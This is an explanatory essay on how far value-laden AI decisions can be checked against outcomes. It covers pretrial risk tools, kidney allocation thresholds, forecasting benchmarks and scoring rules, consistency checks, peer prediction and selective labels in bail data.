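# Which value-laden AI decisions can be checked against the facts later, and which never can

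## What it means for a decision to be checked against the facts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people decide whom to hold in jail before trial, which patient to offer a donated kidney, who gets a loan, and which posts a website takes down. Each of these decisions involves a prediction and a judgment about what matters, such as how bad it is to jail someone who would have done no harm compared with freeing someone who then hurts another person. A decision that depends on both is value-laden. For some of these decisions, later events show whether the prediction was correct. For others, the evidence is incomplete or the decision itself destroys it, and in a few cases people dispute whether there is any fact to check. How far anyone can trust an AI system with a value-laden decision depends a good deal on which of these situations applies.

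A decision is checked against ground truth, a fact established independently of the decision-maker that makes the judgment right or wrong. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant a measurement taken at ground level rather than a reading of an image from above. In machine learning it usually has a looser meaning, the answers that developers treat as true when they train and test a model. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every such set of answers. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset with labels from a field guide, whose compilers labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. In another example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy, and a new model reached 92% after researchers regrouped the same pixels into five types.

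Ground truth in the strict sense requires only that the outcome be independent of people's judgment, even if people chose the categories used to describe it. What happens to someone who eats a mushroom doesn't depend on whether people classify it as "poisonous". The argument is still right about labels, which is a good reason to ask where any "true" answer came from.

### A prediction and a weighing of errors

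Pretrial detention is a convenient case for taking a value-laden decision apart. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on the likelihood of a new arrest. Suppose that a court can turn such a score into a probability p that the defendant will do serious harm if released. The court can make two mistakes. It can jail someone who would have been harmless, at a cost D, or it can free someone who goes on to do harm, at a cost H. If correct decisions count as costing nothing, detention has an expected cost of (1 − p)D and release has an expected cost of pH. Detention is the cheaper option when

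pH > (1 − p)D, that is, when p > D/(D + H).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the court acts. If harm after release is four times as bad as needless detention (H = 4D), the threshold is 20%. If the two are equally bad (H = D), it is 50%.

Suppose two courts agree that a defendant's risk is 30%. The court with the first weighting detains him, because detention comes to 0.7D and release to 1.2D. The court with the second weighting releases him, because detention still comes to 0.7D but release comes to only 0.3D.

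Nothing that happens afterwards can show which court has the right weighting. If the second court frees the man and he commits an assault, that is consistent with a 30% risk, since about three in ten such defendants would do harm. If a thousand such defendants go free and 300 of them do harm, the prediction has passed a fairly demanding test, but the courts still disagree about whether sparing 700 harmless people from jail is worth 300 harms.

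The same arithmetic applies whenever someone has to act on a probability. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gave doctors a version of it, deriving the probabilities of disease at which to test or treat a patient. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses a chemotherapy example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as treating a patient needlessly, and the threshold is again 20%.

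In one current AI case, the weighting of two possible errors is unusually explicit. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient, partly because they deteriorate while coordinators offer them down a priority list. Coordinators can skip the list, but then they pass over people who were ahead in the queue. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, give a weight of β to skipping the list needlessly and a weight of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney on it. Their system keeps a kidney on the list when its probability of acceptance within 100 offers is at least 1/(1 + β). They set β at 0.5, which puts the threshold at two thirds. They tested the system's predictions on 21,574 kidneys, but testing on more kidneys could not have shown that β should be 0.5. The system acts alone only when its whole 99%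 confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold, which happens for 93.5% of kidneys, so β also helps determine which cases go to a human reviewer.

Reporting plain accuracy involves a value judgment, even though it looks neutral. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that accuracy is the measure that results from giving false positives and false negatives equal weight. Someone who tunes a sentencing tool for accuracy has therefore treated wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

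Facts have some bearing on D and H. Whether a month in jail makes people lose their jobs is an empirical question, and so is how people compare jail with crime. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked respondents how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. But these answers don't establish whether a court should adopt the median respondent's preference, and Stevenson and Mayson found nothing close to a consensus on what level of risk justifies detention.

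Their argument also exposes an assumption in the formula above. Correct detentions counted as free, yet jail is just as unpleasant for someone who would have committed a crime. The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a general version that assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes:

threshold = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

Here TN is the value of releasing a harmless person, FP of jailing one, TP of jailing a dangerous person and FN of releasing one. With TN and TP at zero, FP at −D and FN at −H, the threshold reduces to D/(D + H). If jail does harm D to everyone in it, TP becomes −D and the threshold rises to D/H. With H = 4D, that raises it from 20% to 25%. With H = D, it is 100%, so the court would need certainty. The median respondent regards a month in jail as about as bad as an aggravated assault, which makes H about equal to D. Stevenson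 and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one violent offence.

Long calls this expected-value model only one position among several. Needless detention arguably violates a right, and how to weigh rights against risks is an open question. A decision-maker might also be risk-averse, or care about what people deserve. So the choice to use the formula is itself a part of the decision that outcomes don't test.

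### Calibration, and the trouble with single outcomes

A threshold works as intended only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all defendants with a stated risk of 30%, for example, about 30 in 100 should go on to do harm. In Long's example of miscalibration, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and judges who don't know this jail everyone who scores 8 or above. A black defendant with a score of 8 then runs a 40% risk of needless detention, compared with 20% for a white defendant. This factual error changes the weighting just as openly setting a lower threshold for black defendants would, though nobody chose the change.

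Calibration is hardest to check where one error is far worse than the other. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines software that either acts by itself or hands a case to a human reviewer. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a review, the software should act only above 90% confidence, and for calibrated models the threshold with the lowest total loss in the tests was close to that. If a wrong action is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%. There, the comparison between two ways of setting the threshold rested on only a few errors in a thousand items, five with one method and one with the other.

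Calibration is also a property of batches of decisions. A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether the decision before it was good. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that must send each new claim either to ordinary handling or to specialists. A claim that looked routine on the available evidence may turn into expensive litigation, and a badly handled one may settle quietly. If the insurer later labels the first decision "wrong" and the second "right", its records will reflect a fair amount of luck.

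Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate the two senses of "correct" that get mixed up here. A decision is *normatively* correct, in their terms, if it matches the true state of affairs, as when a school fails a student who did cheat. It is *epistemically* correct if it follows from the true probability, given the evidence, and the threshold that the decision-maker has chosen. A school can fail an innocent student while being epistemically correct, and the student has a legitimate complaint all the same. (They also say plainly that choosing the threshold is an ethical decision, and then leave it aside.)

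People find it hard to keep these senses apart. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants about medical decisions and gambles and how each had turned out, then asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. Participants rated the same decision higher when it turned out well, even though they knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again.

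### Verifiable and non-verifiable judgments

Some judgments can never be compared with an outcome. In *Noise*, their book on unwanted variation in human judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call a judgment verifiable if a true value will come to light and non-verifiable if it won't. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes their examples of non-verifiable judgments, "fictitious problems or long-term forecasts", and their advice to evaluate the process of such judgments instead of the result. Variation between judges can still be measured, because that requires only several judgments of the same case, which is the idea behind the noise audit.

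In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), the psychologists Mellers, Baker and colleagues treat agreement with ground truth and logical coherence as the two "gold standards" of judgment. When neither is available, they use "silver standards", which test whether a person judges similar cases alike and different cases differently. These are useful, but a judge can meet both and still be consistently wrong.

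The book also concedes that error is hard to define for evaluative judgments, because there is no true value to compare them with. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a sceptical review, focuses on this problem because criminal sentencing is one of the book's main examples of noise and seems to be an evaluative judgment. The review has a point, because two judges who give very different sentences for the same crime are treating people unfairly, but it doesn't follow that either missed a correct number of years.

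The label "non-verifiable" covers cases with little in common. A forecast for 2060 has an answer that will come too late to be useful, while a question about a fictitious company has no answer. We can sort the cases better by asking four questions.

1. Is there a fact at all? Whether a defendant commits a robbery next year is a fact. Whether preventing one robbery justifies jailing ten people for a month is at least not something that anyone can look up.

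2. Does the decision leave the fact observable? A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, as Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, point out. What the bank lacks is a counterfactual outcome: what would have happened had it taken the other decision. When a whole dataset has this gap for every case that went one way, it has selective labels. Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes, but only with assumptions that they often cannot verify.

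3. Does the record measure the fact faithfully? Courts care about crime, and police records contain arrests. An arrest is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Alvarez (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that the well-known analysis of COMPAS used re-arrest within two years as its ground truth. On that measure a burglar whom nobody catches counts as harmless. A tool can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and badly calibrated to crime.

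4. Does the fact arrive in time to correct anything? The consequences of Helzner's insurance decisions unfold over months or years, and in that time the same system may process thousands more claims.

The first two questions are harder to separate than the list suggests. Schoeffer and colleagues hold that when a decision rules out the alternative, the missing outcome is indeterminate in the world itself, and no new information could fill it in. On that view, an unobservable counterfactual is close to being no fact at all. The questions are also worth asking separately of a decision's two parts, since a prediction can pass all four while the weighing beside it fails the first.

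### When the standard is in dispute

People sometimes agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether a word applies. The dispute over the risk-scoring tool COMPAS, for example, was about what "fair" means. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of black defendants who were not re-arrested as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants, and called the tool biased. Its makers answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Both sets of figures can be true because, as Long explains, a tool whose scores mean the same thing for both groups will produce unequal rates of the kind ProPublica found whenever the groups have different underlying rates of arrest.

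W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) gave the classic account of such quarrels. People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what would settle the question, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may not. Gallie imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction or swerve, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs are the true champions. An essentially contested concept expresses approval of an achievement that changes with circumstances and has several parts, which people can rank differently. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the word. Gallie thought that such disputes were genuine, and that good arguments sustained them but never ended them.

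Gallie argued that the supporters share an exemplar, an earlier team whose play they all admire and try to carry on. This was his reply to the objection that they are using one word for two things and should stop. The reply may not work for "fair" or "toxic". Long argues that equal false positive rates in themselves have nothing to do with fairness, and if he is right, at least this dispute has a correct answer. But as long as informed people disagree about what a criterion means, it is a contested standard, and the labels in a dataset of "toxic" comments will depend partly on whom the developers asked.

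### Why past human decisions are not ground truth

Where no outcome is available, developers commonly test an AI system by how often it matches people's decisions. Blunt (2025), in *Golem.AI*, compares this with the experimenter's regress, a problem in the sociology of science that Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch popularised. Scientists can tell that a new instrument works only by checking that it gives the correct result, but they may know the correct result only from an instrument that works. Blunt finds two versions of this circular problem in AI. In the first, developers train a system on past hiring or parole decisions and declare it a success when it reproduces them. That shows the system is good only if the past decisions were good, which nobody has shown. In the second, developers want a system that decides *better* than people do, so they can no longer test it by its agreement with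 people, and no other measure has replaced that test. Training on the decisions of especially careful people doesn't help much, because someone would then have to show that careful people decide better.

Blunt argues that scientists escape the regress through debate and provisional agreement, and that AI decisions need the same kind of public scrutiny. The diagnosis seems too broad. Blunt lists lending among the decisions that lack an objective standard, but borrowers repay or default, and a bank can compare its predictions with what happened to the loans it made. The regress applies fully to decisions about how to weigh errors, and to predictions whose outcomes never appear.

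The kidney system has a mild form of this problem because it predicts whether a patient's transplant team will accept an organ, which is itself a human decision. Pollack and colleagues warn that past decisions "record what was done rather than what should have been done". They therefore had an AI agent compare 113 of the system's learned rules with published research and clinical guidance, and recommend keeping each rule, reversing it or sending it for further review. This checks the medical content of the rules against outside evidence, but the check is only as good as the literature. No clinical study could supply the value of β.

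## Forecasts of public events, which resolve on a date or never

Forecasts of elections, interest rates and sports results come close to the ideal of a judgment that anyone can mark right or wrong. Somebody records the outcome on a known date, and the forecast rarely changes it. The forecaster can also leave the weighing of goods and harms to whoever acts on the forecast. If AI systems can build a track record of judgments checked against the facts anywhere, they should be able to do it here. But many of the questions people most want forecasts on will resolve too late to be useful, or won't resolve at all.

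### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and another gives 60%. If the bank cuts, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.16. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.36. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

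Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If the event's real chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), the uncertainty in the event itself, and (f − p)² is zero only when f = p. If the real chance of a rate cut is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, against 0.28 for a forecast of 80%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. On that measure, a forecaster who believed the chance was 60% would get the best expected score by forecasting 100%.

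*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of scoring into a continuing public test of AI systems. All its questions are about the future, so no system can have seen the answers in training. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a version that releases a new round of 500 questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from public data series (for example, will there be more riots in the Philippines than usual over a given month?). The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites (for example, will a human set foot on Mars by 2030?). Each night the software checks which questions have resolved and updates the scores.

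Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so their raw scores aren't comparable. On market questions, the main leaderboard subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. If the market price scored 0.09 on a question and a forecaster scored 0.04, the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.05.

These questions ask about dates from a week to ten years ahead, but any system that entered in 2026 can be checked against outcomes only on questions that resolved within months. The original design partly filled the gap by scoring forecasts on unresolved market questions against the human crowd's latest forecast. That is reasonable near the resolution date, when crowds tend to be close to the truth, but before then the score measures agreement with people.

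### Where AI forecasters stand

The human standard in these tests is the superforecaster, someone with consistently excellent results in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which put a system from the company Cassi AI at the top. The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and obtained p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference, so none of these gaps would be surprising if the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This doesn't prove that they are, but the institute wrote that its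 wide, overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

It also has not collected superforecasters' predictions since 2024. This was the main objection from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. Its *Not So Fast* argued that the comparison was between constantly improving software and a one-time set of forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and barely updated them, although teams that discuss and update do better. The company has a commercial interest here, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the old baseline among its own caveats. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

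Good Judgment also raised the possibility that AI systems copy market prices, which many of them receive with the question. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the price they had been shown. 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. On a scale where constant answers of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the benchmark's own test models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. They would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged. So even when forecasts can be checked against clear outcomes, a good score may mostly reflect what the market's traders know.

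The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having professional forecasters and AI systems compete in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a tiny difference compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually, but together the two projects are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast near-term public events about as well as the best people.

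### A question for 2040

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tried such systems on a question with a much later date. Philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. A system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to answer 7%, and one from a rival, Preseen, answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question's ambiguous wording.

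This agreement is some evidence that the answers contain little noise. If one system had given 7% and another 60%, at least one of them would have been badly wrong. The comparison found no such gap, but all three could still be wrong in the same way. Such systems are usually well-known language models with added research tools, so their training probably overlaps, and all three had access to the same 50-year history of failed cold vaccines. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be.

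Forecasters do sometimes all make the same error. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, that year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

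The outcome in 2040 may be little help in judging which system gave the better probability. If colds have halved by then, the two systems' Brier scores will be 0.865 and 0.832. If they haven't, the scores will be 0.005 and 0.008. A useful comparison would need many similar questions. There may also be no reliable figure to look up, because the US has no routine surveillance of colds across the population, according to the output of FutureSearch's system.

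The difference between 7% and 8.8% matters to a funder only if the funder's decision threshold lies between them. By the formula in the previous section, a funder with a threshold of 8% regards a missed success as 11.5 times as bad as a wasted grant, and waiting until 2040 wouldn't test that judgment either.

Alexander was less impressed by the systems' agreement on a question he cared about. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he describes asking for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He decided that this was probably not the kind of question such systems answer well, and admitted that his doing so was "a bad look". He may still be right, because the systems' record is on near-term questions, and it is unsettled how well that record predicts accuracy decades ahead.

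Forecasts of catastrophes pose a harder problem than forecasts of distant events. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the employee collects only if the firm survives. In that case the Brier score, where lower is better, is f², with f the reported probability of bankruptcy. The employee therefore does best to report f = 0, whatever the real risk. A pandemic or war that killed the people who score the forecasts would have the same effect. It would also make any surviving record misleading, because a system that had always answered 0% would have a perfect score for as long as anyone could check it.

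### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Forecasts can be checked for logical consistency before the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) take a question, generate others that are logically related to it, put each to the AI system separately, and test whether the answers obey the laws of probability. If a system gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and the Republicans 60% as well, the two forecasts can't both be right.

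The size of the mistake can be measured in money. Suppose the system will pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. A trader who sells the system both contracts receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency with a more elaborate version of this guaranteed profit.

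They then tested whether consistent systems are also accurate. They ran ten kinds of check on systems built from eight language models from 2024, using questions that had already resolved, some from forecasting platforms and some they had generated from news articles. The results varied widely between checks. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that less consistent systems also had worse Brier scores.

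| Check | What it requires | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
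| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |

The conditional check is the most informative of these, perhaps because a system needs some grasp of how two events are related to pass it. The negation check takes only arithmetic, and the systems that did worse on it were, if anything, slightly more accurate on the news questions.

I'd not be justified in reading too much into the high figures.

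 Few systems took part, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so part of the correlation reflects general ability. With all ten checks combined, the profit measure had a correlation with accuracy of 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. The systems' error rates on a general-knowledge exam did nearly as well, at 0.55 and 0.38. (A second, statistical measure of inconsistency did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

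Another experiment provides evidence against using consistency as a substitute for accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers to related questions to make them consistent with one another. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they didn't reliably become more accurate.

A forecaster can be consistent and still be inaccurate. For example, one forecaster gives each of ten governments a 90% chance of falling this year and a 10% chance of surviving. Each pair of numbers adds up to 100%, so the forecaster passes the negation check. If only one government falls, the forecaster's average Brier score is (9 × 0.81 + 0.01)/10 = 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A second forecaster gives each government a 10% chance of falling and, when asked separately, an 85%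 chance of surviving. Those numbers add up to only 95%, but the second forecaster's average score on whether each government would fall is 0.09.

Longer lists of consistency checks also have this limit. A forecaster who takes every answer from a single imaginary world will pass all of them, however little that world resembles the real one. The checks can show that at least one answer is wrong, which is useful for a forecast that won't resolve until 2040, but passing them is little evidence that the answers are right.

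### Scoring forecasters against one another

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. As Lehmann describes it, the organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups, asks them all the same question, and pays the members of one group according to how close their median answer is to another group's. If everyone expects the other group to try to be accurate, the best way to match its answer is to work out the truth.

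Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions that did resolve, so they could check whether it worked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group was paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, another was paid for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters, and a control group had neither incentive. Those paid to predict the superforecasters were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the control group.

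That is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants had to match a team they had good reason to think knew better, whereas in the method as proposed, two similar groups predict each other. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of the effects of policies on COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe the true effects, so the study showed only that the method can be carried out.

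Reciprocal scoring can expose a careless or eccentric forecaster, but not an error that both groups share. It also gives a forecaster with private knowledge a reason to withhold it, since the other group probably lacks it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using the method for long-range and existential risks, where this is a serious weakness. The problem could be worse with AI systems, because two copies of one model would match each other almost perfectly and earn excellent scores even if their forecasts were wrong.

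Peer prediction also compares people's reports, and it makes explicit assumptions about why honest reports should be related. Lehmann explains it with academic reviewers; the numbers here are invented. Suppose half of all submitted papers are good, and a reviewer likes 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should think it 80% likely to be good, and so expect another reviewer to like it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A reviewer who dislikes it should put that probability at 32%. The editor asks each reviewer only for a verdict, converts "like" into a forecast of 68% and "dislike" into 32%, and scores that forecast against another reviewer's verdict.

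If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer scores better by being honest too. Someone who liked the paper has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for lying. But if all the reviewers agree to reject everything, each of them gets a forecast of 32% for something that never happens and scores 0.10, which is better than they would do by telling the truth.

In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers on a fixed fee were more truthful. The game made collusion easy and honesty took no effort, so it may be an unusually harsh test. A variant called the Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, so that the organiser needn't know beforehand what people expect. It also has equilibria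 in which people report falsely. Most experiments on it told participants that honesty would maximise their reward, which makes people more truthful but hardly tests the mechanism. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

Even a perfect version would only get people to report what they believe. An AI system that sincerely reports a mistaken 7% would pass.

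### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen *if* they do something. Such a conditional forecast can be tested only if the condition comes true. If a city asks for forecasts of shop sales with and without a congestion charge, then decides against the charge, only the forecast without it can be checked against actual sales. The bank in the previous section has the same problem, because it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

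AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports in his November post that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap when it tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. New measurements were a few months away.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead people about cause and effect. In Alexander's example, the economy may well be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, because voters turn to them when the economy is already bad. The forecast would then be accurate without showing whether electing Democrats does harm. To study whether AI systems can distinguish a correct prediction from a causal effect, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change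 one thing and watch what follows. This lets them observe both outcomes, which nobody can do with an election.

Another difficulty arises when the forecast influences the choice. In a decision market, people forecast what would happen under each option, and the decision-maker uses those forecasts to choose. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast chance of success, and will pay a forecaster according to the Brier score for that product, where lower is better. The forecaster believes product A has a 60% chance and product B a 5% chance. An honest forecast leads the company to launch A, with an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead claims that A has only a 4% chance, the company launches B, and the honest 5% for B has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie about A improves the forecaster's score, and the company loses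 a good product. The forecast for A can never be checked, because the company never launches A.

The computer scientists Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder proved that strict incentives for honesty in such a market require some randomisation. The decision-maker must give every option at least a small chance of being chosen, and must weight the scores to compensate. For example, the company could launch the product with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, and divide each score by the probability of launching that product. The score for the less favoured product is then multiplied by 20 to offset its being counted only 5% of the time. On average, each forecast contributes its full Brier score whichever product the company prefers, so the forecaster can no longer gain by steering the choice.

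The decision-maker can make the chance of picking the worse option as small as they like, as long as it isn't zero. But the smaller the chance, the rarer and larger the payments that keep forecasters honest. A company might accept this randomisation for product launches. A government deciding whether to go to war is unlikely to choose at random against its own judgment even one time in 1,000. Randomisation also doesn't work for forecasts of catastrophe, because the outcome determines whether anyone is left to pay the forecasters.

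## Pretrial release, where the outcome is seen only for people set free

Whether a released defendant misses a hearing or commits a crime is a fact, and courts learn it within a year or two if they learn it at all. But they mostly see outcomes for the people they chose to release. A judge can't test his predictions by releasing a few defendants he believes are dangerous, as a company can by occasionally launching a product it expects to fail. Even for the people released, police records miss many of the crimes they commit.

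### What the tools predict and what the judge decides

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that many US courts use, gives the judge three scores. As Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the scores rate the risk that, before the case is resolved, the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. The first two scores run from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag. Court staff calculate them from nine factors, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. Age is the only demographic factor, so race and gender are not used.

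Researchers usually test COMPAS on whether a defendant reoffends within two years, a period that can extend long after the pretrial case has ended.

Neither tool is AI in the sense most people now have in mind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in criminal courts in *Man and Machine* and found that most risk tools use older statistical methods. The PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The owner of COMPAS publishes little about it, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is close to a weighted sum. The only machine-learning tool they could find in real use advised Pennsylvania's parole board. But a more sophisticated tool would be just as hard to check, because the outcome would still be seen only for people set free.

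In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues studied the PSA, the judge chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. A signature bond releases the defendant on a promise to return, while cash bail requires a deposit first. According to *Psychological AI*, cash bail often means jail for people who are too poor to pay. Other defendants pay and go home. Some who get a signature bond stay in jail anyway because another authority, such as immigration, has asked the jail to hold them.

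The judge also sees a recommendation of either "signature bond" or "cash bail". A fixed formula produces it from the three scores and other considerations, including the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct. So the recommendation depends on a judgment about how much each kind of error matters, as well as on a prediction.

### What the missing outcomes hide

Imai and colleagues ran a trial in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of the cases. In the 943 control cases, where the judge didn't see it, the judge imposed cash bail in 238 and gave signature bonds in the other 705. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20% of those 705 people, or 141, failed in some way. We still couldn't determine from these figures what the failure rate would have been if the judge had released everyone without bail.

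If none of the 238 people given cash bail would have failed, the rate would have been 141/943, or 15%. If all of them would have failed, it would have been (141 + 238)/943, or 40%. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from the data where in that range the true rate is. This is the simplest form of the selective labels problem. The range is 25 percentage points wide because 25% of the defendants got cash bail, and a larger sample with the same bail rate wouldn't narrow it.

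The trial's real outcomes give these ranges:

| Outcome | Failures among the 705 with signature bonds | Lowest possible rate if all 943 had signature bonds | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 218 | 23% | 48% |
| New crime | 211 | 22% | 48% |
| New violent crime | 36 | 4% | 29% |

For violent crime, the outcome people fear most, the highest possible rate is more than seven times the lowest.

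The truth is probably between these extremes, but an analyst can't safely estimate it by assuming that defendants with cash bail would have behaved like released defendants with the same age and record. The judge knew more than the analyst does, having in every case a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes hearing about the defendant's job and family. If something in that account led the judge to impose bail, two defendants who look identical in the data may have been quite different.

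Cash bail doesn't always mean detention, and 53 of the 238 people given cash bail committed a new crime. If we assume that all 53 would still have done so with no money at stake, then at least 264 of the 943 people would have committed a new crime if all had been given signature bonds. That narrows the range for new crime slightly, to between 28% and 48%. The assumption seems reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

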